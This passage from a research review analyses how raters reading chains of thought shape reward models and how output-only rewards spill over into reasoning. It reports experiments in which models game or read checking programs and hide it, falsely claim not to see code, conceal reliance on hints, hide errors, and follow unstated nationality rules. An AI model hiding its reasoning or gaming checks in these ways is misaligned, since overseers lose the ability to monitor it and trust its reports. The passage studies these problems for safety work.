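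The critics have the better case on what the experiment shows about ordinary training. If a model cannot find the right answer, it can earn more reward only by learning to sound convincing, and a competent developer would try to avoid that situation. But the critics do not dispute the general risk, and the reply is right that raters often cannot check what they read. Participants in the exam experiment could not, and they accepted about half of the wrong answers in every condition.

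### What people like to read

Raters may also prefer a response because its reasoning is pleasant to read. This preference would matter even if it had no bearing on whether the answer is right, and people cannot always tell which reasoning helps them.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting a solution, including a direct answer, a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They recruited 50 people through university classes and gave them arithmetic problems, logic problems and factual questions. GPT-5 wrote all the solutions, which originally reached the correct answer, but the researchers planted an error in some of them to see whether participants could find it.

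Participants liked the plan best, with 26% of the votes, compared with 22% each for the plain chain of thought and the series of smaller problems. When a solution contained an error, they found the step containing it 95.5% of the time in the plain chain of thought but only 57.1% in the plan. They also raised fewer false alarms about correct solutions in the plain format (7.7%) than in the plan (19.2%) or the smaller problems (20.8%).

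The paper reports a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among 50 participants, the plan beat the plain chain of thought by only two votes, and the plain version got the highest ratings for reliability and ease of understanding. Each error rate rests on roughly two dozen judgements, so the gap in false-alarm rates could come from only three mistakes. The difference in finding errors is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. More people chose the format that splits the reasoning into smaller problems than any other as the best for locating errors, yet it produced the most false alarms.

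Raters' taste can also conflict with what is useful for training. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning, 25 for each kind. The questions were about overlapping events, such as which employer someone worked for while holding another job. One group read R1's raw chains of thought. The others read summaries of those chains, explanations written afterwards, or short accounts that the researchers generated by rule so that every step was correct.

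Participants rated the raw chains of thought about 3.4 out of 5 for qualities such as being easy to follow, and the rule-based accounts between 4.5 and 4.9. They also found the raw text far more mentally demanding, rating it 4.65 out of 5, against 2.31 for the rule-based accounts. But when the researchers trained smaller models to imitate each kind of reasoning, the raw chains of thought led to the most accurate answers in all but one model. The rule-based accounts, which people liked best, led to the least accurate answers.

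If raters' preferences did influence a model's reasoning, they might therefore make it easier to read but reduce performance. DeepSeek accepted a small drop in performance when it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. However, Bhambri and colleagues asked people to rate the reasoning itself rather than choose between answers, and trained their models by imitation on a single type of question. Their results show that the reasoning people prefer can differ from the reasoning that is most useful for training, but not that rating outputs would make a model's reasoning more readable and its performance worse.

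Participants in the exam experiment also had to say whether the text they saw helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the arguments DeepSeek-V3 wrote afterwards, but for only 56.5% of R1's own chains of thought, even though R1, not V3, had produced the answers. People seem to prefer a clean explanation of an answer to the messier reasoning that came before it.

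The length of the reasoning could limit all of these effects. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite an average of over 15,000 tokens, or pieces of words, for one small reasoning model on mathematics questions. In their own test, 18 people understood the reasoning more accurately, and with less effort, from interactive diagrams than from the raw text. A rater with many comparisons to get through would probably skim 15,000 tokens of raw text. They would then judge it by its opening, its layout or whatever else stood out, and could easily miss a passage that matters for safety.

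### Thoughts that people object to

The effect that matters most for monitoring is how people judge a good answer when the reasoning before it contains a bad motive. It also has the least evidence, as none of the experiments above tested it. The closest is the study by Park and colleagues, in which contradictions and invented claims lowered agreement with a verdict by 0.7 to 0.8 points out of a possible 6. But those were mistakes, and readers may react quite differently to a plan to deceive someone.

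It is unclear whether reading the reasoning would make raters judge a response more harshly or more favourably. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program, considers writing code that only passes the tests, then decides against it and fixes the program properly. One rater might mark the response down because the model considered cheating, another might give it credit for refusing, and a third might judge only the program, as instructed. If raters differ in this way, their reactions could partly cancel out. If most of them mark the response down, their labels favour responses whose reasoning never mentions cheating, including those from a model that would have cheated.

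Such passages are probably rare in the everyday requests that make up much preference data, so even a strong reaction to them might change few labels. But developers read the chain of thought to find these passages, and an average effect measured on ordinary exam or hiring questions is little evidence of how raters react to them.

### Judging one answer and comparing two

The main limitation of this research is that participants nearly always judged one answer at a time, while a preference label usually records a choice between two. This matters particularly for persuasion. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater's choice depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. If reasoning makes every answer seem more credible by the same amount, showing it with both responses leaves that difference unchanged. Reasoning can change the difference only if the two chains of thought differ.

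A rough calculation with the exam results illustrates this, on the untested assumption that the log-odds of accepting an answer can serve as its Bradley-Terry score. A correct answer would then score 0.31 points higher than a wrong one when people saw only the answers, and 0.94 points higher when they saw the chains of thought. Raters comparing the two would choose the correct answer about 58% of the time without the reasoning, 72% with it, and 70% with the text that argued both sides. That text made people more cautious about wrong answers, but this advantage would mostly disappear because a rater who must choose one of two responses cannot reject both.

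By this account, showing the reasoning would improve labels for questions with a definite answer. But people may read responses differently when comparing them. Palod and colleagues mention earlier work in which users who saw each response in isolation trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. Readers who see both might notice differences they would otherwise miss, or give too much weight to superficial ones.

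Some research examines how people compare responses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a chain of thought. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements as they read a prompt and two candidate responses. In about half of the comparisons, annotators reread a response, most often the one they ended up choosing. They rarely reread the prompt. Annotators agreed with each other more when they reread and less when they took a long time. Adding a chain of thought to each response would give raters much more text, and the same method could show how much of it they read.

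*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) examines which qualities of an explanation go with being preferred. Three annotators scored explanations from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, on separate attributes, and the study compared the scores of the chosen and rejected explanations. The study cannot show whether an explanation changed anyone's opinion of the answer, because it did not compare votes from people who saw the explanation with votes from people who didn't.

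The tasks also differ from those in preference data because exam problems, hiring decisions based on a formula and planted errors all have a correct solution. In the exam and hiring experiments, people earned money for finding it. Human comparisons are mainly used for tasks with no such solution, where raters can learn less about correctness from the reasoning and are more open to being swayed by persuasion and taste. The nearest match is the moral judgements in the study by Park and colleagues, where the quality of the reasoning affected how far people agreed with the verdict.

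## What a reward model learns from raters who read the reasoning

A reward model that doesn't see the chain of thought can still learn which outputs tend to come with reasoning that raters like. It can't reproduce a rater's reaction to the reasoning itself, so how much it learns of the raters' preferences about reasoning depends on how well the output predicts the reasoning.

The case for this link is mostly mathematical. None of the studies below trained a CoT-blind reward model on labels from people who had read the chain of thought, so the size of the effect in real preference data is unknown.

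### The average that the reward model fits

Let h(x, c, y) be a rater's score for a response with prompt x, chain of thought c and output y. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer response A to response B with probability

P(A preferred) = σ(h(x, c_A, y_A) − h(x, c_B, y_B))

The reward model's score r(x, y) has no place for c. Suppose the outputs y_A and y_B meet in many comparisons, each time after different reasoning. The reward model must make one prediction, q, for all of them. If A wins a share w of the comparisons, the average loss is −w log q − (1 − w) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals w. Training therefore pushes the scores towards

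σ(r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B)) = w = average of σ(h(x, c_A, y_A) − h(x, c_B, y_B))

where the average runs over the reasoning that came with each output. The raters' reaction to the reasoning can reach the reward model only by changing this average.

For example, suppose two outputs, A and B, are equally good, but tidy reasoning comes before A 80% of the time and before B 20% of the time. Suppose also that tidy reasoning adds 1 to a response's score with raters.

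| Reasoning in the comparison | How often | A's win rate | Contribution to A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy for A only | 64% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Tidy for both or neither | 32% | 50.0% | 16.0% |
| Tidy for B only | 4% | 26.9% | 1.1% |

A wins 63.9% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score A about 0.57 above B, even though the outputs are equally good and the model was never given any reasoning.

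Suppose instead that tidy reasoning comes before each output 80% of the time. Raters like it as much as before, but comparisons where only A has it are as common as those where only B does, so each output wins half the time and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero when tidiness depends only on the prompt, for instance because hard questions lead to messy reasoning whatever the model answers.

Even then, the raters' taste adds noise to the labels. Suppose output A is one point better than the other output, and each output independently has a 50% chance of following tidy reasoning. A's average win rate is then 71.1% instead of 73.1%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.90 points instead of 1. It still ranks the outputs correctly, but it is slightly less sensitive to quality.

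In real data, the same long output almost never appears twice, so the reward model cannot average over repeated comparisons. It has to generalise from features that outputs share, such as length, layout or an explicit check of the result. A more capable reward model can pick up subtler features, so it might also learn more of the raters' preferences about reasoning. This is inferred from how the averaging works, and an experiment would be needed to confirm it.

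### What leaves a trace in the output

Raters therefore cannot penalise a thought by this route if it leaves no trace in the output. Suppose a model considers inventing a figure, decides against it and writes the answer it would have written anyway. A rater may mark the response down, but the reward model gives that answer the same score whatever reasoning came before it. If such thoughts are no more common before this answer than before the answers it is compared with, the raters' objections only add noise.

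If the model does invent the figure, the output may show signs of it, such as a precise number without a source. Raters who read the plan will reject many such responses, and the reward model can learn to penalize any response that contains an unsourced number, even if the reasoning behind it was honest.

Information about correctness should reach the reward model more reliably than raters' tastes do. If the reasoning helps raters see that "12" is the right answer to a problem, they have learned a fact about the output that holds whichever chain of thought came with it. But a reward model that cannot solve such problems may not recognise the right answer to a new one. It might instead learn the surface features of answers that came with convincing reasoning.

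When a model repeats parts of its reasoning in its answer, as OpenAI trained o1 to do, the reasoning also becomes easier to predict from the output. Traces of the reasoning may not be obvious to a person. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that a model acting as a judge could pass on a preference for a particular animal just by choosing between sequences of numbers, though the effect was inconsistent across animals. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on selected pairs from an ordinary preference dataset made several models more sycophantic or misaligned, and cites earlier work in which pairs selected this way looked unrelated to the trait. In both cases the experimenters used a model to find the signal, so human raters may not produce anything like it, but developers can't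 rule out a trace just because they don't see one.

### Preference learning with hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general theory of this problem. It defines hidden context as any information that affects preference labels but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes who the rater is, what instructions the rater had, and facts that the rater can observe but the learning system cannot, such as a chain of thought that only the rater sees.

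Their main theorem is that Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An output's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, a finite set of outputs, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores. With only two outputs, the ranking matches the result of their direct comparisons, as in the example above. With three or more, the ranking of any two also depends on the other outputs in the dataset. If tidy reasoning helps A win comparisons with a third output, A could overtake B.

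The theory also shows that the ranking matches the outputs' average scores with raters if the hidden context adds random variation that is independent and identically distributed across outputs and meets a mild technical condition on its shape. This result offers little protection here, because an output's average score already includes the average effect of the reasoning that came with it. If raters like tidy reasoning and it usually comes before A, that raises A's average score, and a reward model that recovers the averages perfectly will still favour A.

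When that condition fails, the ranking can differ from the order of the average scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most users come from richer families and mildly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority need the information badly. Comparisons record which response each user prefers but not how strongly, so the reward model learns to favour leaving the grant out.

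The same property limits how far raters can punish a rare but alarming thought. Suppose output B is 0.3 points better than A, but one time in ten its reasoning contains a thought that lowers its score with raters by 5 points. B's average score is now 0.2 points below A's, but B still wins 51.8% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.07 above A. A 10-point penalty would barely change this result, because raters can reject a response only once. A thought that appears in a tenth of B's responses can affect only a tenth of the comparisons.

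Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. They train a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number, then calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each distribution)

A low r² means that much of the variation in raters' judgements comes from something missing from the reward model's input. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's public preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed and the model's input didn't identify which was which.

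The mixture also affected which responses an ordinary reward model preferred. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, the researchers compared the scores of a safe response and a harmful one. The reward model trained on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, the one trained on helpfulness labels 52.4%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. So information missing from a reward model's input can change what it rewards in a way that matters for safety. However, the hidden variable was a deliberate difference in instructions, which probably affects labels far more than seeing the reasoning would.

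The r² measure would also miss the part of the raters' taste that matters most, which is the part the reward model has already learned. In the A/B example, 36% of the variance in the tidiness bonus lies between the two outputs. The measure would treat that 36% as a real difference in quality between A and B, and would attribute only the remaining 64% to hidden context. A low r² might still show that something unseen had influenced the raters.

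*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar problem in terms of causal inference. To estimate how a response's features affect people's choices, researchers commonly assume that no unobserved factor influences both. The paper gives the example of a user's expertise, which can affect both the texts the user compares and the choice between them. A visible chain of thought also breaks the assumption, because it helps produce the output and affects the rater's verdict. A reward model given only the outputs cannot separate the effect of an output's feature on raters' choices from the effect of the reasoning that usually came before it, and more data of the same kind would not help.

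### When the rater sees less than the model

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the opposite mismatch, in which the rater lacks information that the model in training has. In one example, an AI agent has to install graphics software and can suppress error messages. The rater sees only a log of its work. If the log doesn't mention part of the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped that part or tried it, failed and hid the error. When the rater isn't suspicious enough, training favours hiding errors.

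The paper calls this deceptive inflation. It occurs when raters overestimate a policy's performance more than they would an optimal policy's, and the policy looks better to them than the optimal one as a result. The other failure is overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real performance to keep raters from underestimating it. For example, an agent might print a long, unwanted log to prove that an installation succeeded.

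Their first main theorem is that a policy that looks optimal to the raters but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that the raters' feedback does not favour. The theorem assumes that what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened, that comparisons are unlimited, and that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, given their beliefs about what they cannot see.

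The paper's second result is that even a developer who knows the raters' beliefs perfectly and has unlimited comparisons may be unable to determine the true values. Raters make the same choices if the values change in any way that averages to zero under their beliefs, whatever they see. In the graphics example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the raters' choices reveal only an average of the values of the two cases. In another of the paper's examples, however, the choices determine the values up to a constant.

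Lang and colleagues describe the theory of hidden context as complementary to their own, because it deals with information that the learning algorithm lacks, while theirs deals with information that the raters lack. Showing raters the chain of thought can turn the second problem into the first. If the chain of thought reveals that the agent hid an error, the rater knows about the error, but a CoT-blind reward model still receives only the clean log.

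Suppose that 20% of clean logs hide an error and that raters take 3 points off when they read the agent's admission in its reasoning. Clean logs would then win 41% of comparisons against an output as good as an honest clean log, and the reward model would score them about 0.37 points lower than that output. This makes hiding errors less attractive, as it should, but the agent also loses 0.37 points when it installs everything correctly and quietly. A long log that proves success would gain an advantage over a short one. Letting raters read the reasoning could thus reduce deceptive inflation but encourage overjustification.

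### Biases that more labels do not remove

Developers collect many labels partly so that individual raters' quirks cancel out. This works for independent errors that are as likely to favour one response as the other, but not for a preference that most raters share.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through this for a different hidden variable, the rater's state of mind. It suggests that stressful working conditions may lead raters to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a share f of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing such a response by δ, the response's overall win rate rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, its win rate against an equally good response rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted score gap rises from zero to about 0.12. These values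 are illustrative, and the paper presents the effect as a hypothesis to test.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also make correlated judgements. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much statistical precision as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure.

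The same formula applies when only some raters can read the reasoning. In the A/B example, seeing the reasoning raised A's win rate by 13.9 percentage points. If only a fifth of the labels came from raters who saw it, the rise would be 2.8 points, and the reward model's preference for A would fall from 0.57 to about 0.11. Labels from AI judges that see only the outputs would dilute the effect in the same way, but adding more labels in the same proportions would not change it.

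In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a shared bias for which there is more evidence: sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. They show that if raters favour agreement, the reward model can learn to score agreement above correction, and training can then amplify the tendency. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. However, agreement appears in the output, so the reward model can learn that bias directly. Raters' preference for certain reasoning can affect the reward model only to the extent that the output predicts that reasoning, so its effect should be weaker than that of an equally strong preference for agreement.

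That prediction also depends on which model wrote the responses. Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect labels on responses from the current family of models, because other models write differently. If a reward model learns that step-by-step answers come with careful reasoning, it will keep rewarding those answers after the policy has stopped reasoning carefully before writing them. New labels would correct this if raters still saw the reasoning, because the reward model would then learn whatever connection exists between the two in the new responses.

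### What corrupted labels do to a reward model

Experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggest that a developer can't reliably tell whether reasoning has swayed the raters, either by asking them or by testing the reward model.

In the experiment on raters, 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. For four of the choices, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. Many justified the rejected response with details taken from it, and their explanations were about as long as those for their real choices. The swaps came after participants had chosen, so the result does not show that the original labels were wrong. But it suggests that raters' own accounts are poor evidence of whether the reasoning influenced them.

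Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference data after randomly reversing some of the labels, and measured the reward margin, which is the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it took 32.6%. These figures roughly match the averaging argument, which predicts that an ideal Bradley-Terry fit would lose half its margin when about 20% to 25% of labels were reversed, for pairs that start up to two points apart.

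Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, measures how often the model gives the higher score to the response that raters chose. It changed little despite the damage from reversed labels. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed it was still above 61%. The test would be even less useful for detecting a learned preference for certain reasoning. If the raters who supplied the test labels had also read the chain of thought, a reward model that had learned their preference would score higher.

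The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels for which the two responses were closest, the small model's preference changed in 40% of cases, compared with 23% for the 30% with the clearest difference. Reasoning is most likely to sway raters when the responses are close. In the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point bonus raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 73% if the two are tied, but only from 95% to 98% if it already leads by three points.

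Random reversals only imperfectly model the effect of raters reading the reasoning. In an ideal fit, randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels shrinks the gap between two responses' scores without changing their order. But a taste that raters share pushes the labels in one direction, so it can put the worse response ahead. We therefore cannot tell from Wu's percentages how many labels the reasoning would have to sway before a reward model began to favour the wrong outputs.

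### When the reward model reads the explanation

Reasoning can influence reward much less through raters than when the reward model itself receives the reasoning as input. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested the latter case in *Truthful or Fabricated?* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They gave it multiple-choice mathematics problems along with a "math book" of worked solutions, including one for the problem being asked, and told it not to use the solutions. The reward model then scored the full response, including the step-by-step explanation.

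When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the reward model gave lower scores to correct responses that admitted using them than to correct responses that did not mention them. Without that instruction, an admission did not lower the score. The reward model could not detect whether a response had in fact relied on the solution, so a response that used it without saying so avoided the lower score.

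The researchers first used the reward model to choose the best of 16 responses. Compared with a single response, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solutions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. Most of the accuracy gain did not come from cheating, since accuracy rose slightly more when the book did not contain the relevant solution, from 57.7% to 78.2%. The advantage of having the solution therefore fell from 17.0 to 15.1 percentage points.

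A second task gives clearer evidence. The prompt told the model to choose a pronoun for someone described by their profession and to avoid gender stereotypes. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.9% to 73.1%, but only from 49.0% to 50.0% when a neutral word replaced the profession. Admissions of using a stereotype also rose, from 22.9% to 32.6%, but by less than reliance on the profession did. These admission rates are uncertain because the model that identified admissions often flagged responses in which human readers found none.

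Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model on preferences from two reward models. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was available, and the explanation did not disclose that the model used it.

| Training | Mathematics, one response | Mathematics, majority of 16 | Pronouns, one response | Pronouns, majority of 16 |
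|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.4% | 27.6% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| With the smaller reward model | 28.3% | 35.8% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| With the larger reward model | 24.8% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| With the larger reward model and a disclaimer | 25.6% | 34.3% | 12.1% | 15.2% |

Unfaithful explanations became more common in most cases, though the smaller reward model had almost no effect on the pronoun task. The last row shows the paper's proposed remedy. The researchers ran each question again without the forbidden information. If the model had given the correct or stereotypical answer only with that information, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used it. The reward model could then penalise the behaviour even when the explanation did not reveal it. Across both reward models and two versions of this method, unfaithful explanations became less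 common in 14 of 16 comparisons.

A CoT-blind reward model would give a correct answer the same score whether or not the reasoning admitted to using the solution. Raters who read the admissions could still lower that score slightly. If 2.2% of the responses with a given answer contained an admission and raters rejected all of those, the answer would lose about 0.04 points against an equally good competitor. Every response with that answer would lose the same amount, so the model being trained could not avoid the loss by giving the same answer without the admission.

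## How a reward on outputs alone changes the reasoning

Rewarding only a model's outputs still changes how it reasons, because each training update affects the whole response, including the chain of thought. Researchers call this change spillover, and it is the last step by which raters' preferences would reach the model's reasoning. Several experiments have produced spillover, but their rewards were mostly rules or penalties written by the researchers, and none came from a reward model trained on human preferences.

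### How the reasoning gets credit

The policy writes a chain of thought c and then an output y, so the probability of the whole response to a prompt x is

π(c, y | x) = π(c | x) × π(y | x, c)

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Leaving out the KL penalty, that direction is

∇J = average of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(c, y | x)
= average of r(x, y) × [∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, c)]

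Here ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes a piece of text more probable. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the reward multiplies each of two terms, one for the reasoning c and one for the output y. The reward r(x, y) therefore affects how likely c becomes, even though it doesn't depend on c.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, apply an update of this kind to every token in a response. *Learning to Be Monitored* also updates both the reasoning and answer tokens. If a response has 1,000 reasoning tokens and 100 output tokens, about 91% of the tokens that receive credit or blame are reasoning tokens.

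Over many responses, what matters for a chain of thought is the average reward of the outputs that follow it:

V(x, c) = average of r(x, y) over the outputs the policy writes after c

Reasoning with an above-average V becomes more common. If a feature of the reasoning doesn't affect the output, it doesn't affect V either, so its frequency should change only by chance.

A reward on outputs alone can still change the reasoning. The same weights produce both, so an update that makes answers more cautious or better organised may do the same to the chain of thought, even when the reasoning has no influence on the reward. Drori, Marks and colleagues call this "parametric feedback spillover" in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025, for ICLR 2026). They use "conditional feedback spillover" for the reinforcement of reasoning that makes rewarded outputs more likely.

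If separate models wrote the reasoning and the output, the output's term would contain none of the reasoning model's weights, so parametric spillover would stop. Conditional spillover would continue, because the reasoning would still affect the output.

The two mechanisms can also work against each other. Suppose the reward penalizes a word in the output, but the model needs that word in its reasoning to solve the problem. Training then pushes the word out of the reasoning through the shared weights, but it also reinforces chains of thought that keep the word, because they lead to more correct answers.

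### The rest of the A/B example

In the example of outputs A and B, raters gave tidy reasoning a one-point bonus, and the reward model learned to score A 0.57 above B although the two were equally good. Suppose the policy writes A 80% of the time after tidy reasoning and 20% of the time after untidy reasoning. If B's score is zero, tidy reasoning earns 0.46 on average and untidy reasoning 0.11. The advantage of tidy reasoning is

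0.57 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.34

A reward model given the reasoning as input could learn the full bonus and give tidy reasoning an advantage of 1. Rewarding outputs alone therefore passes on about a third of the raters' preference for tidy reasoning.

The strength of the link between reasoning and output matters both when the reward model learns from the labels and when the policy learns from the reward model. If tidy reasoning came before A 60% of the time and before B 40% of the time, the reward model would score A 0.19 higher, and tidy reasoning would gain 0.2 × 0.19 ≈ 0.04. Because the two effects multiply, a link one-third as strong produces about one-ninth of the pressure.

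Some algorithms change these proportions, including DeepSeek's, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group of responses. If A and B were the only outputs and nothing else affected the reward, the 0.57 would cancel out, and tidy reasoning would keep 60% of the advantage it would have if the reward model read it. In practice, responses also differ in quality, and those differences would probably account for most of the spread.

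The pressure toward tidy reasoning lasts only while such reasoning makes A more likely. Training also teaches the policy to write A directly. Once the policy writes A 95% of the time after tidy reasoning and 80% after untidy reasoning, the advantage of tidy reasoning has fallen to 0.57 × 0.15 ≈ 0.09, and it reaches zero when the policy always writes A. Readers of the output might then wrongly assume that tidy reasoning came before it.

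The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its reference model, also limits the total change. The policy that maximises J is

π*(c, y | x) = π_ref(c, y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential depends on the output but not on the reasoning. Ideal training would therefore make A more common without changing how often tidy reasoning comes before A. In the example, tidy reasoning starts at 50% of all responses and can rise to at most 80%, its share before A, however small β is. With a reward model that read the reasoning, it could approach 100%. If β is 1, the shares are 58% and 73%.

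Real training can overshoot this limit. With little or no KL penalty, the policy may stop producing untidy reasoning before it learns to follow such reasoning with A, and the reward would not then bring that reasoning back. Shared weights can also prevent the policy from changing its outputs without changing its reasoning. Still, the calculation suggests that in a well-regularised run, conditional spillover makes the reasoning more like the reasoning that already came before rewarded outputs.

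### Penalties on what the output says

The online post *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique?* suggested that a model penalised for writing the number 5 in its answers would also avoid it in its chain of thought, even when the number would help with the mathematics, because the same weights produce both. Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, tested much the same idea with words in place of the number 5. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on text puzzles. It earned one point for a correct answer and lost reward when its output had a certain property.

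In one puzzle, the model learned which objects set off a detector and had to predict whether a new object would. Each use of the word "detector" in the output lowered the reward, up to a cap. The word also became less common in the chain of thought, and it disappeared in one run, which the researchers say they picked for its clear result.

In another set of experiments, the model could use a computer terminal. The researchers altered the puzzle's target answer so that honest solutions always failed, and the model could pass only by reading the answer in the checking program or changing that program. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning too, but the model passed as often as before and still read the answer from a variable of that name.

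The researchers then replaced the word penalty with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read the model's short explanations of its commands but not the commands or the chain of thought. The model talked less about reading the checking program in both its explanations and its reasoning. In most responses, it claimed in the output that it could not see the code, even though it read the code in the same turn. Its pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty.

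Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, listed several caveats in a comment on the note. The cheating was easy and needed little or no reasoning. Each model trained on a single task, which it could pass only by cheating. The judge graded explanations with the commands removed, which Shah considered about as close as one could get to grading the reasoning without looking at it. He also doubted that the result was alarming. The judge's penalty, when computed on the chain of thought, fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the model also solved fewer tasks.

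Marks agreed with the caveats but replied that longer training had produced a stronger effect. After 40,000 episodes instead of 10,000, the penalty on the chain of thought was 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, compared with an average pass rate of 82.6% in the shorter runs. This weakens Shah's suggestion that obfuscation lowers performance, though it was only one run. Marks also said the word penalties were the first the team had tried, so the results do not come from a long search for a setting that worked.

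Tomek Korbak, who led the paper that proposed the raters' route, asked whether the model might just have become less likely to write a particular word anywhere. That could explain the results for "detector" and "ground truth", but not those with the judge, which penalised a topic. He also expected less spillover in larger models and in models with more reasoning training.

Drori and colleagues extended the work to three settings and averaged ten training runs for each result. Qwen3-8B did a version of the terminal task and was penalized either for using the word "verifier" or when a judge found mentions of reading the checking program. With either penalty, the model nearly always submitted the correct answer, but its reasoning mentioned reading the program less often.

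In another setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion of the right answer. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the model had to use the hint to do well. When a judge penalised outputs that mentioned the hint, the chain of thought also mentioned it much less often, although the model still relied on it. This is the clearest case of spillover making reasoning less informative, because the researchers knew that the hint had determined the model's answer.

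The third setting is harder to interpret. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied when the output contained the fully expanded derivative. The expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning too. But the model could solve the problem without expanding the derivative, so this spillover may reflect a change of method rather than concealment.

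Drori and colleagues conclude that output-based training "generally causes feedback spillover". Whenever the output penalty fell and the task reward rose in their experiments, the monitor also detected less in the chain of thought. This supports the claim for penalties on something the output would otherwise mention, but three purpose-built settings don't justify the word "generally". They note that the model left out only reasoning it did not need to write down. Where a task requires written reasoning, conditional spillover should leave the necessary steps in place.

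Shared weights may not explain the whole effect. In the research note's "ground truth" experiment, using separate models for reasoning and output brought the phrase back in only 5 of 10 runs.

### What a model says about a rule it has learned

Penalties can remove something from the reasoning, and a reward can also teach a model a new behaviour that its reasoning never mentions. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study posted online, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to recommend approving or rejecting loans. The correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. Apart from small rewards for the format, the reward depended only on the recommendation.

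After training, the model followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses (42.8% before training), usually when restating the applicant's details. When two applicants differed only in nationality, it called a $1,090 gap between income and expenses minor for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

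The reasoning still affected the decision. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt and kept the reasoning fixed. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. So the model had learned to write a favourable or unfavourable case depending on nationality, and the recommendation mostly followed from that case.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* uses the same kind of loan task to explain how this could happen. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, after reasoning that may have nothing to do with Canada. The reward reinforces that reasoning along with the approval. Reasoning that openly relies on nationality would earn the same reward, but a chat model rarely writes it, so training rarely reinforces it.

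The study then tried other rules, based on attributes such as age, education and income. It measured how the model's use of an attribute in its reasoning correlated with correct answers before training. When the correlation was positive, training tended to make the model use the attribute more often, and when it was negative, less often. Conditional spillover predicts this pattern, which corresponds to the difference between 0.8 and 0.2 in the A/B example.

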